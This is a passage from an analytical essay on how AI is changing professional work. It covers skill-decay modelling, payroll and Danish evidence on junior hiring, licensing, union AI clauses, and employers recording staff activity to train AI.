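Catrinescu sets out this problem in a mathematical model that builds on work by Caosun and Aral. A worker's skill changes according to:

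change in skill per year = κ × [*M* × (1 − *u*) − *S*]

Here *S* is a worker's current skill, *M* is the highest level she could reach, *u* is the share of her work she gives to AI, and κ is the speed at which she learns or forgets. If *u* stays the same, her skill settles at *M* × (1 − *u*), so someone who gives AI 40 percent of her work ends up at 60 percent of *M*.

The equation assumes that people learn nothing from work done with AI, which is too pessimistic for some uses. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, customer support agents remained more productive during outages of the AI tool than they had been before they started using it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had probably learned good replies by reading them. The assumption fits better when a person accepts finished work without studying it.

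Catrinescu adds that juniors become experts only by practicing on work that AI cannot do. The supply of new experts then depends on the number of juniors, the share of their work they do unaided and the share of the firm's work that is still beyond AI. Suppose the share of a firm's work that AI can do rises from half to three-quarters, which halves the share beyond AI. If the number of juniors stays the same but they do only half of their work unaided instead of all of it, the supply of new experts falls to a quarter of its old level.

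In her main simulation, the firm runs short of senior staff in 2032. The loss grows from about 1.5 percent of the firm's work by 2035 to 9 percent by 2050, so managers who look only a few years ahead have little reason to prevent it. The dates are rough guesses because the model depends heavily on how fast AI takes over work that requires judgment, which nobody has measured.

One reply is that professions can train people deliberately instead of relying on the work that AI leaves for them. Pilots already practice emergencies in simulators, and doctors treat patients under supervision during residency. AI could make such training cheaper and better, as the coaching trial suggests. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial with 54 learners, those who used a language model inside a realistic coding workspace improved more than those who used the same model as a plain chatbot. *Responsible Use of Artificial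 Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for ultrasound specialists, recommends that trainees keep practicing without AI so that they can recognize its mistakes. Tests without AI could also show who has learned to do the work.

This reply is convincing for skills that a teacher can describe and test, but less so for judgment that comes from years of unusual cases, because a simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of. The aviation evidence also suggests that trainees need to practice diagnosing problems and choosing what to do, not just carrying out the procedure. Supervised work on real cases offers more of that practice, but it is slow and expensive.

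A firm that pays to train a junior on difficult work for years risks losing her to a competitor that trained nobody. Medicine limits this problem by requiring residencies, which public money helps fund in the United States. Most programmers and analysts have no equivalent. In Catrinescu's simulation, a firm that deliberately gives juniors difficult work to do unaided keeps its senior staff within 2 percent of what it needs, but it accepts lower-quality work in the meantime.

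Some employers may still think it worthwhile to train junior staff. Although employment of young workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. It shifted these jobs from coding to working with customers. That may produce good managers, but it is less clear that it will produce engineers who can find a serious error in AI-written code.

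The shortage would matter less if AI could do the senior work too by the time today's experts retire. Employers cannot count on that or wait to find out, because people who will be senior engineers or specialist doctors in the late 2030s have to start training now.

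## What has happened so far to professionals' pay and jobs?

Most experienced professionals seem to have kept their jobs and pay since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But American employers have hired fewer workers in their early twenties for jobs in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service. Economists disagree about how much AI is responsible for this, partly because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time.

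### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to others their age. That estimate allowed for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales. The August 2026 version uses a simpler comparison, which shows the gap growing from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent by June 2026.

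The 2026 version follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the ADP records from 2021 on. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew by about 10 percent. The exposed groups therefore ended with about 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

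Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so the records show no mass displacement.

Few of the young workers seem to have lost a job they already had. The gap opened because employers hired fewer of them, while the rate at which they left exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

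The declines were concentrated in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. Anthropic sorts conversations with its model Claude by whether the user delegates a task or works through it with Claude. In jobs where delegation was one standard deviation above average, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. This link weakened steadily with age. In jobs where people mostly worked with Claude, employment of those aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more.

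The main weakness is that ADP's customers are not typical of the economy. The sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, it was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

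The two sources agree much better about professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew 25 points faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones according to the survey, but 7 points slower according to ADP. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the difference. Some young people may also have found office jobs in hospitals, schools or government when private firms hired fewer of them. If so, the national loss is smaller than the 19 percent figure suggests, but the loss in typical white-collar firms is real.

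### Job postings and seniority

Age is only a rough guide to seniority, because a 40-year-old who changes careers may start in a junior job. Other researchers have therefore used résumés and job postings to study seniority directly. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that fewer people were entering junior roles. A Census Bureau study by Tucker used government records and found a similar decline in the hiring of young people, although those records list workers' industries but not their occupations.

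Studies like Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's count a firm as using AI if its job postings ask for AI skills. This method may miss a law firm that gives every employee a chatbot but never mentions it when recruiting. Postings are also an unreliable measure of the number of jobs. Wiles and Horton found that AI can lead employers to advertise more positions that they are less intent on filling.

Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that AI exposure explained much less of the fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Remote work is a plausible explanation, since beginners who rarely meet their colleagues are harder to train. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as payroll records allowed, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. The first study measured seniority by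 role and the second by age, which may partly explain why their results differ.

### Denmark

The ADP records do not show which employers use AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) collected that information in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and occupations. The survey covered eleven exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, software developers, journalists and teachers.

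Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people in the same occupation who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users earned about 9 percent more if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent more if it did not, but these gaps already existed before ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

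Work changed more than pay did. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. If employers were replacing juniors with AI, employment should have fallen more where they used it. The Danish result is therefore the best evidence against blaming AI for the American decline. It is not conclusive, because employers who have not yet adopted AI may still put off hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon.

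The method would also miss any effect that users and non-users shared. For example, AI might make legal advice so cheap that all lawyers earn less, including those who don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, since the eleven occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark held steady at 20 percent. A more serious limitation today is that their records end in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably carry out long tasks.

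### What executives report

Executives report that AI has had very little effect on jobs. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90 percent said AI had not changed how many people their firm employed over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed sales per employee. The average reported effect on employment ranged from a fall of 0.14 percent in Britain to a rise of 0.32 percent in Australia.

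The survey has no comparison group, so each executive had to guess how many people the firm would have employed without AI. The question covered the whole workforce and didn't ask about juniors or professionals separately.

These answers conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs therefore amounts to about 1 percent of all employees. An executive could easily overlook that, especially if the firm had hired fewer graduates without laying anyone off.

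The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, with larger cuts in the United States (1.2 percent) and Britain (1.4 percent). A group of British executives who expected cuts attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. None of these forecasts include jobs at companies that do not exist yet.

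### Interest rates, overhiring and the pandemic

American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were slowing their hiring. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped firms from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Any of these could have reduced openings for young programmers.

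Overhiring by technology companies and the tax change cannot explain most of the decline. The estimate hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms.

They tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

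| Comparing occupations with similar... | Firms in the records since 2018 | Firms in the records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| (No adjustment) | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference here. The measure of sensitivity to rates uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected consulting firms or banks. But the gap kept widening after rates began to fall. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the same economists accept that interest rates affect total employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much.

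The end of the pandemic boom explains some of the longer decline. Office work held up better than other work in 2020, and young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, but the other 17 came afterwards, when a return to normal should have ended. However, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, so AI cannot have started the decline.

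Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the estimate by half or more, and none of the four estimates in the last two rows is statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. But AI may do best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates. Among occupations that few graduates enter, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed ones, which supports the AI explanation.

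AI therefore probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has established how much. The fall was steepest in the American states where people use Claude most, which supports a role for AI, but the Danish comparison of workplaces counts against it. The Danish study measured adoption more directly, but it ended eighteen months earlier, when the tools could do less.

### Steady pay and the expertise model

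Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries followed much the same trend in jobs more and less exposed to AI, at every age. Their ADP payroll data leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in well-paid, exposed occupations, so a cut in a programmer's share awards would not appear in them.

The investment firm Apollo estimated in July 2026 that pay had grown more slowly in highly exposed occupations. The estimate is weak evidence of a general decline because it comes from an investor, rests on very few such occupations and shows no significant effect on top earners.

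Autor and Thompson's expertise model seems to predict that automating basic coding, which is most of a junior programmer's expertise, would lower junior programmers' pay and might increase their number. Instead, there are fewer junior jobs and pay has held steady. The base pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT appeared, although the difference has since narrowed.

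The prediction changes if AI is simplifying the work of programmers as a whole. Basic coding is the easy part of a programming team's work, and what remains requires experience. We can compare both versions of the model with payroll records for exposed jobs.

| | Juniors' pay | Number of junior jobs | Experienced workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes the expert part of a separate junior job | Falls | Same or higher | No clear prediction |
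| AI takes the easy part of one shared job | Steady or higher for those still hired | Lower | Rises |
| Payroll records | Little change | Lower | Little change |

The second version fits better, but not perfectly. Starting pay rose slightly faster for older people hired into exposed jobs. But among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs than in others.

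The first version could still be right if salaries adjust slowly. Employers may be reluctant to offer new graduates less than they paid last year's, even if AI has made a beginner's work less valuable, so they would hire fewer beginners at the old salary. If so, junior pay should eventually fall and some of the jobs should come back. A third possibility is that AI can now do nearly everything some employers wanted from a junior, just as automatic exchanges could do nearly everything telephone operators did. The model would then not predict more junior jobs.

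Evidence from Denmark offers some support for the idea that AI opens jobs to newcomers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, especially to IT support and office work, which do not require formal credentials. The users who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew about 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but they were too few to affect the average. Changing jobs may also have led people to use chatbots, since those in a new job have more reason to ask for help.

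### Graduates and the official figures for 2026

The latest American figures show a weak market for new workers but no surge in unemployment. According to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the hiring slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

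Construction added 8,000 jobs that month, and manufacturing added 13,000, helped by heavy investment in AI. Liu and colleagues forecast that demand will move in this direction, but one month of data is weak evidence. The counts are also grouped by industry, so an accountant at a car factory counts as a manufacturing worker. They therefore cannot show whether professional employment rose or fell.

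Hourly wages grew 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year before. If output per hour did not also fall, labor's share of income probably declined. Inflation alone can cause such a decline for a year or two, because wages often lag behind prices, so the decline would not be evidence of automation.

*College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that recent graduates' unemployment rate had fallen to 5.2 percent in the latest figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, but that 42.5 percent of those with jobs were in work that does not usually require a degree. Many graduates blame AI for their difficulties, but economists are less sure, as Gaines (2026) reports in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*.

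The most recent academic test found no jump in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer in school. They compared June to August 2026 with the previous four summers, because this group's unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work. The rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier years, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either.

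Junior hiring could have fallen despite these results. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a restaurant counts as employed. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, most of the earlier summers in the comparison already include some of its effect. A monthly survey includes few people in any narrow age group, so it can easily miss a moderate change.

The figures so far count against the most dramatic forecasts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment is well below that range, although the five years do not end until 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he had expected more displacement by now.

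### Four years of data and a change that took decades

Professionals' base pay has not fallen as fast as handloom weavers' pay did. Weavers' weekly pay fell by about 4 percent a year between 1806 and 1815, according to the rough estimates available. At that rate, professionals' pay would have fallen by about 14 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. A fall that large would be obvious in the ADP records, which contain nothing like it.

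A slower loss could already be under way. Kogan and colleagues linked earlier inventions to an average loss of only about 2 percent over five years. The Danish study covers two years and can rule out only effects larger than 2 percent, so it could not have detected a loss that small.

Pay and jobs have also changed in a different order this time. Weavers' pay fell between 1820 and 1831 while their number hardly changed, whereas young professionals now find fewer openings but earn about as much as before if they are hired. This is probably because entry is controlled differently. Almost anyone could take up weaving, and a merchant could lower the price he paid for the next piece of cloth. An employer decides how many graduates to hire but seldom cuts salaries, so people who are not yet in the profession lose out first.

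The opposite happened to telephone operators. Those already in the job suffered most, while newcomers found other work. Economists do not yet know whether young people who miss a first professional job today will do as well as those newcomers. Feigenbaum and Gross made a ten-year comparison for operators, and the same comparison for young people who could not find a programming job in 2024 will not be possible until 2034.

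The starting date also affects the results. A study of weavers in the first four years after Crompton invented the mule in 1779 would have shown them benefiting from machinery. Most studies so far cover years when professionals used chatbots mainly for answers and drafts, and only the newest figures include much work by agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their employment indicators every month, so a sharp fall in hiring at firms like ADP's customers should show up quickly. Losses among experienced professionals would be harder to see if employers cut bonuses and share awards first.

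## What protects professionals' status and bargaining power, and is it giving way?

The law forbids anyone without a license to do much of the work of doctors and lawyers, a protection that printers and glassblowers never had. Programmers, analysts and most writers don't need a license, and few belong to a union. Some professionals have won contract terms on AI since 2023. These terms usually give them notice, credit or the right to overrule the AI, but seldom stop an employer from hiring fewer people.

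### Where professional standing comes from

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that a profession's standing rests on its control of a field of work, which he called its jurisdiction. Occupations compete for jurisdictions. In the early twentieth century, for example, American psychiatrists took over many of the personal problems people had once brought to the clergy. A profession has to defend its claim in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and it can win in one of these while losing in another. A statute may allow only doctors to diagnose, even though experienced nurses on a busy ward do much of the diagnosing.

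Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A lawyer, for example, works out what kind of dispute a client has, reasons about what to do, and then negotiates or files a claim. Inference is the hardest step for outsiders to take over. Anyone can do it if a simple rule leads from the problem to the remedy, but clients stop trusting reasoning so obscure that success looks like luck. Professions have done best when others respect their judgment but cannot copy it. AI that learns from examples can copy some of this judgment.

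Professionals are also protected because clients have trouble judging their work. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1963 that a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment helped, so she cannot compare doctors the way she compares loaves of bread. He saw licensing and medical ethics as partial substitutes for the knowledge patients lack. Clients who cannot judge the work also find it hard to argue that a bill is too high.

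Licensing is the strongest form of occupational closure. Lawmakers define what counts as practicing a profession, and a board or court decides who may enter it, usually requiring an approved degree and an exam. Practicing without a license can be a crime. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that 29 percent of American workers needed a government license in 2006 and that these workers earned about 15 percent more than similar unlicensed ones. Some of that difference may reflect ability that the survey did not measure.

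Professionals without a license depend more on discretion over their work for their status and bargaining power. A programmer who decides how to do her own work also knows how long it should take and which shortcuts are dangerous, and her manager largely has to take her word for it. Taylor meant his planning offices to end managers' similar dependence on workers in machine shops.

### Predictions from the 1970s

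In 1973 the sociologist Marie Haug predicted that professionals would lose their monopoly on knowledge and, with it, much of the public's deference. She argued that computers could store what professionals knew and that anyone who learned how could retrieve it. She also expected better-educated clients to be more willing to question advice.

Martin Oppenheimer predicted in the same year that professionals would become more like other employees. He expected large organizations to divide up their work, set its pace and pay them a wage, and many professionals to turn to unions. In the early 1980s Charles Derber distinguished control over how to do a job from control over what the job is for. An engineer at a weapons company may choose her own methods but have no say in what the company builds. Derber thought that employed professionals had mostly kept the first kind of control and lost the second.

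Haug was right that clients would look things up, but doctors kept their legal control of medicine and their high pay. American doctors earned about $350,000 on average in 2017, according to a study of tax records by Joshua Gottlieb and colleagues. One reason they kept both is that a patient with a medical library still has to work out which information applies to her. Chatbots make this much easier because she can describe her symptoms in her own words, so Haug's prediction is more plausible now than it was in 1973. But the patient may be no better at judging the chatbot's answer than at judging the doctor's. Even lawyers have cited cases without noticing that ChatGPT had invented them.

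Oppenheimer was right about employment. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors working in physician-owned practices fell from 60 percent in 2012 to 42 percent in 2024. He was only partly right about unions. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that unions represent about 36 percent of American workers in education, training and libraries, but 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. The figure for all workers is 11.2 percent.

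Eliot Freidson, a sociologist of medicine, argued that the professions had survived employment because their own members still set the standards. Senior doctors wrote the guidelines and managed the departments, so an ordinary doctor could lose freedom while doctors as a group stayed in charge. A hospital that adopts a software company's recommendations lets outsiders set some of those standards. AI agents also threaten the control over how they work that Derber thought professionals had kept, because an agent chooses many of the steps itself.

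### What professionals have that craft workers lacked

Professionals start with more resources than most of the craft workers whom machines displaced, though they often lack the craft workers' organization.

| Resource | Craft workers facing machines | Doctors and lawyers | Programmers, analysts and writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal control of the work | Weak or already repealed | Licenses | Usually none |
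| Organization | Often a union, sometimes illegal | Strong professional associations | Usually neither, apart from groups such as Hollywood writers |
| Savings | Usually small | Often large late in a career, with heavy debt at the start | Vary widely |
| Political access | In Britain before 1832, usually no vote | Votes, lobbyists and many members in office | Votes, but weaker lobbies |
| Skills tied to one employer | Few | Some, plus clients who may follow them | Often many |

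Savings let a worker turn down a bad offer. According to the Federal Reserve, the median American family headed by a college graduate had a net worth of about $465,000 in 2022, compared with about $107,000 for one headed by a high school graduate. But much of this wealth is in houses and retirement accounts, and young professionals have little of it. A new American doctor who borrowed for medical school typically owes about $200,000. Young professionals have the least to fall back on, and they are in the age group that employers have been hiring less.

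Skills tied to one employer can strengthen a worker's bargaining power by making her hard to replace, or weaken it by limiting her options elsewhere. A programmer who understands her company's twenty-year-old billing system is hard to replace, but another company will pay little for that knowledge. If AI can read and explain the whole system, she loses her advantage with her employer and doesn't gain one elsewhere.

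Licensing could have spread to programmers. American engineering boards offered a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013, but only 81 people had taken it when the boards announced they would discontinue it. Programmers were in demand, and employers did not ask for a license. A license is much easier to establish before an occupation needs protection, because a legislature is less likely to restrict entry to a field once cheap substitutes are available.

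Even a strong license protects a profession's claim to a task better than it protects the number of jobs. If the law requires a radiologist to approve every scan and AI lets her approve twice as many a day, hospitals need half as many radiologists unless they order more scans.

### Hollywood's writers

Screenwriters are not licensed, but the major studios all bargain with their union, the Writers Guild of America. In 2023 the guild proposed that studios could not use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports that the studios refused and offered annual meetings about technology instead.

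WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the limits on AI that screenwriters won after a 148-day strike. AI does not count as a writer, and a studio must tell a writer if material it gives her contains AI-generated text. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot make her use it. If a studio gives her an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, it must treat her as the first writer instead of paying her only a rewrite fee. This rule spares screenwriters the lower rates that translators get for correcting machine translations.

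The Writers Guild of America's contract does not forbid studios to generate scripts with AI. But studios still have reasons to hire writers, because the contract sets minimum numbers of writers for many television series and American copyright does not protect machine-written text without enough human authorship. The contract's pay rules help only writers who are hired, and there are now fewer writing jobs. The guild's summary of the 2026 deal attributes this to a shrinking industry and does not blame AI.

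The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps all these terms and adds one about training AI. Under the contract text published by the WGA, a studio must notify the guild only if it sells an outside company a license to use scripts to train a commercial generative AI system that is open to the public. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet to discuss "remuneration, if any". A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to give notice under this clause, but the guild reserves the right to argue that its contract or the law forbids such training.

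Most minimum rates rose by 1.5 percent in the first year, less than half the rate of inflation in late 2026, while the studios agreed to put much more money into the writers' health fund. Ninety percent of voting members approved the deal, according to Screen Daily, but only 4,738 voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. The guild kept its earlier gains without another strike, though it gained little new protection as AI became much better at writing. Actors also approved a four-year contract, which their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

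### Journalists, nurses and game testers

Journalists at Politico have shown that AI clauses in union contracts can be enforced. Their contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, bargaining and human oversight. Management introduced two tools without meeting these conditions. One wrote live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate, and the other produced reports for subscribers. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), an arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract. Management later dismantled the tools. The ruling came 15 months after the journalists first complained in August 2024, long after the events the first tool summarized.

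Nurses have mainly defended their right to use their own judgment. About 15,000 struck at New York City's richest private hospitals in January 2026, some for 41 days. Penman-Lomeli (2026) reports in a union magazine article, *New York City nurses win after largest nurse strike in city history*, that they won raises of more than 12 percent over three years and the first AI safeguards in all the contracts. Hospitals had spent $100 million on replacement nurses before the strike began, which suggests how much they still needed people at the bedside.

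The safeguards are modest. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a harsh critic of the union, notes that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may follow her clinical judgment, but that the clause does not stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. The clause could still matter to patients. In Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026), a Michigan nurse describes a badly fitted blood pressure cuff that sends a false reading to the computer. If software acts on that reading, someone with the authority to overrule it has to notice the error. The Michigan nurses bargained for AI guardrails before their hospital had bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic software for nursing, when management had less to give up. Nurses at one New York hospital went further in 2025 and won the right to review AI tools before their employer used them.

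In software, the best-known agreement covers game testers rather than programmers. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, 376 workers won a set of principles on AI, according to their union's CODE-CWA campaign. Their later contract, which took more than two years to negotiate, requires that AI support workers instead of replacing them and that management notify the union and negotiate before introducing new tools.

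Harvard kept much more control. Its *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects the union's proposed AI terms and allows the university to use AI "in its sole discretion". The union can raise concerns in a committee, but Harvard will bargain over AI's effects on working conditions only as far as federal law already requires.

Unlike the American printers' rule of 1889, none of these agreements reserves the new work for existing members. The closest equivalent would be a rule guaranteeing that experienced employees direct and check the AI that takes over their tasks. It would be harder to defend than the printers' rule if employers found that less experienced people could do the checking.

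### Licenses and their cost to the public

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for practicing law without a license. A woman had settled a disability claim with the company and then, according to the suit, used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* (2026) reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that responsibility lies with people who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). If Nippon's argument succeeds, licensing laws could limit what a chatbot tells the public as well as who may appear in court.

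American states have begun to set different limits on what AI may do without a licensed professional. A 2025 Illinois law forbids companies from offering therapy by AI and reserves therapeutic decisions for licensed professionals. Utah, by contrast, began a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions. Doctors check the early renewals, but the system can then work without a doctor approving each one.

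Economists have long objected that protecting professionals from competition raises prices and limits access. In North Carolina, dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth at low prices. The state's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, then sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists to stop. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically exempt from antitrust law.

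Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, provide a better test because some states let them work more independently than others. Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign in infant deaths or malpractice premiums that care was safer. But routine checkups are easy cases. In emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that patients treated by nurse practitioners had 20 percent more preventable hospital stays within 30 days than patients treated by doctors. Still, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time.

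The right amount of protection therefore depends on the task. The case for letting AI do more is strongest where people now get no professional help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received no help or too little for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant with no help may be better off using a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, although a confident wrong answer could make her miss a deadline. A rule that only lawyers may advise her is more likely to protect lawyers' income than to protect her.

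### Recording expert work

Employers could weaken professionals' leverage by recording how they work. An experienced analyst knows which figures to distrust and what to check first, and her employer pays her partly to avoid losing that knowledge. Her finished reports show her conclusions but not how she reached them. A recording of her screen shows more of the process, and a system trained on many such recordings might reproduce part of it after she quits.

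In April 2026, Meta installed software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that employees could not opt out on company laptops. A senior executive described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Platformer compares the program to Taylor's scientific management.

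Employees left flyers around Meta's offices that called the company an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", according to The Next Web (2026). More than 1,800 signed a petition against Meta's program to record their activity for AI data. They were only about 2 percent of the staff, although the program did not record employees outside the United States. In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. It then suspended the program after an engineer found that employees across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the program was still suspended two months later, and that Meta says participation will be optional if it returns.

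The protest won a concession, but the leak seems to have stopped the program. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data. Meta wanted the recordings mainly to teach AI ordinary actions such as choosing from menus, which are a small part of most professionals' expertise.

Professionals' corrections could be more valuable. A lawyer who edits an AI-written contract marks the wrong clauses and writes better ones, which is close to what a developer needs to train the next model. If her employer or its software supplier keeps those edits, her work also helps train AI to do the checking still left to her. She usually gets no extra pay for this, since employers generally own what their staff produce.

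A lawyer who refuses to help train AI loses the fee and barely slows the training, because another lawyer will accept the work. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write and grade training examples, said in October 2025 that it paid more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour. Each contractor keeps the whole fee but bears only part of any resulting fall in the profession's pay. A union or a law can solve this problem by setting terms for everyone at once. Platformer reports that privacy and labor rules prevented Meta from running its program in Europe.

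### Quiet resistance

Employees who cannot bargain can still refuse to cooperate. In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45 percent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. Only 16 percent thought their company was adopting AI for its real business value. The figures come from Software Finder, a firm that helps businesses choose software, and are reported in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The survey is poor evidence of how much resistance slows adoption, because people may use "resisting" to mean anything from ignoring an email about training to entering false data.

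Workers who resisted AI earned about $65,600 on average, compared with $81,500 for those who embraced it. Resisting may have lowered their pay, but managers and other well-paid staff are also more likely to adopt AI and have less reason to fear it.

Some employees hide their use of AI from their employer because they expect to be given more work if they finish early. The machine operators Burawoy studied limited their output for the same reason. Hidden use lets professionals keep the time AI saves and leaves managers uncertain how many people they need. But this lasts only while managers cannot see what professionals are doing, and the software that records work to train AI could also show managers how long each task takes.

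### Bargaining rules or replaceability?

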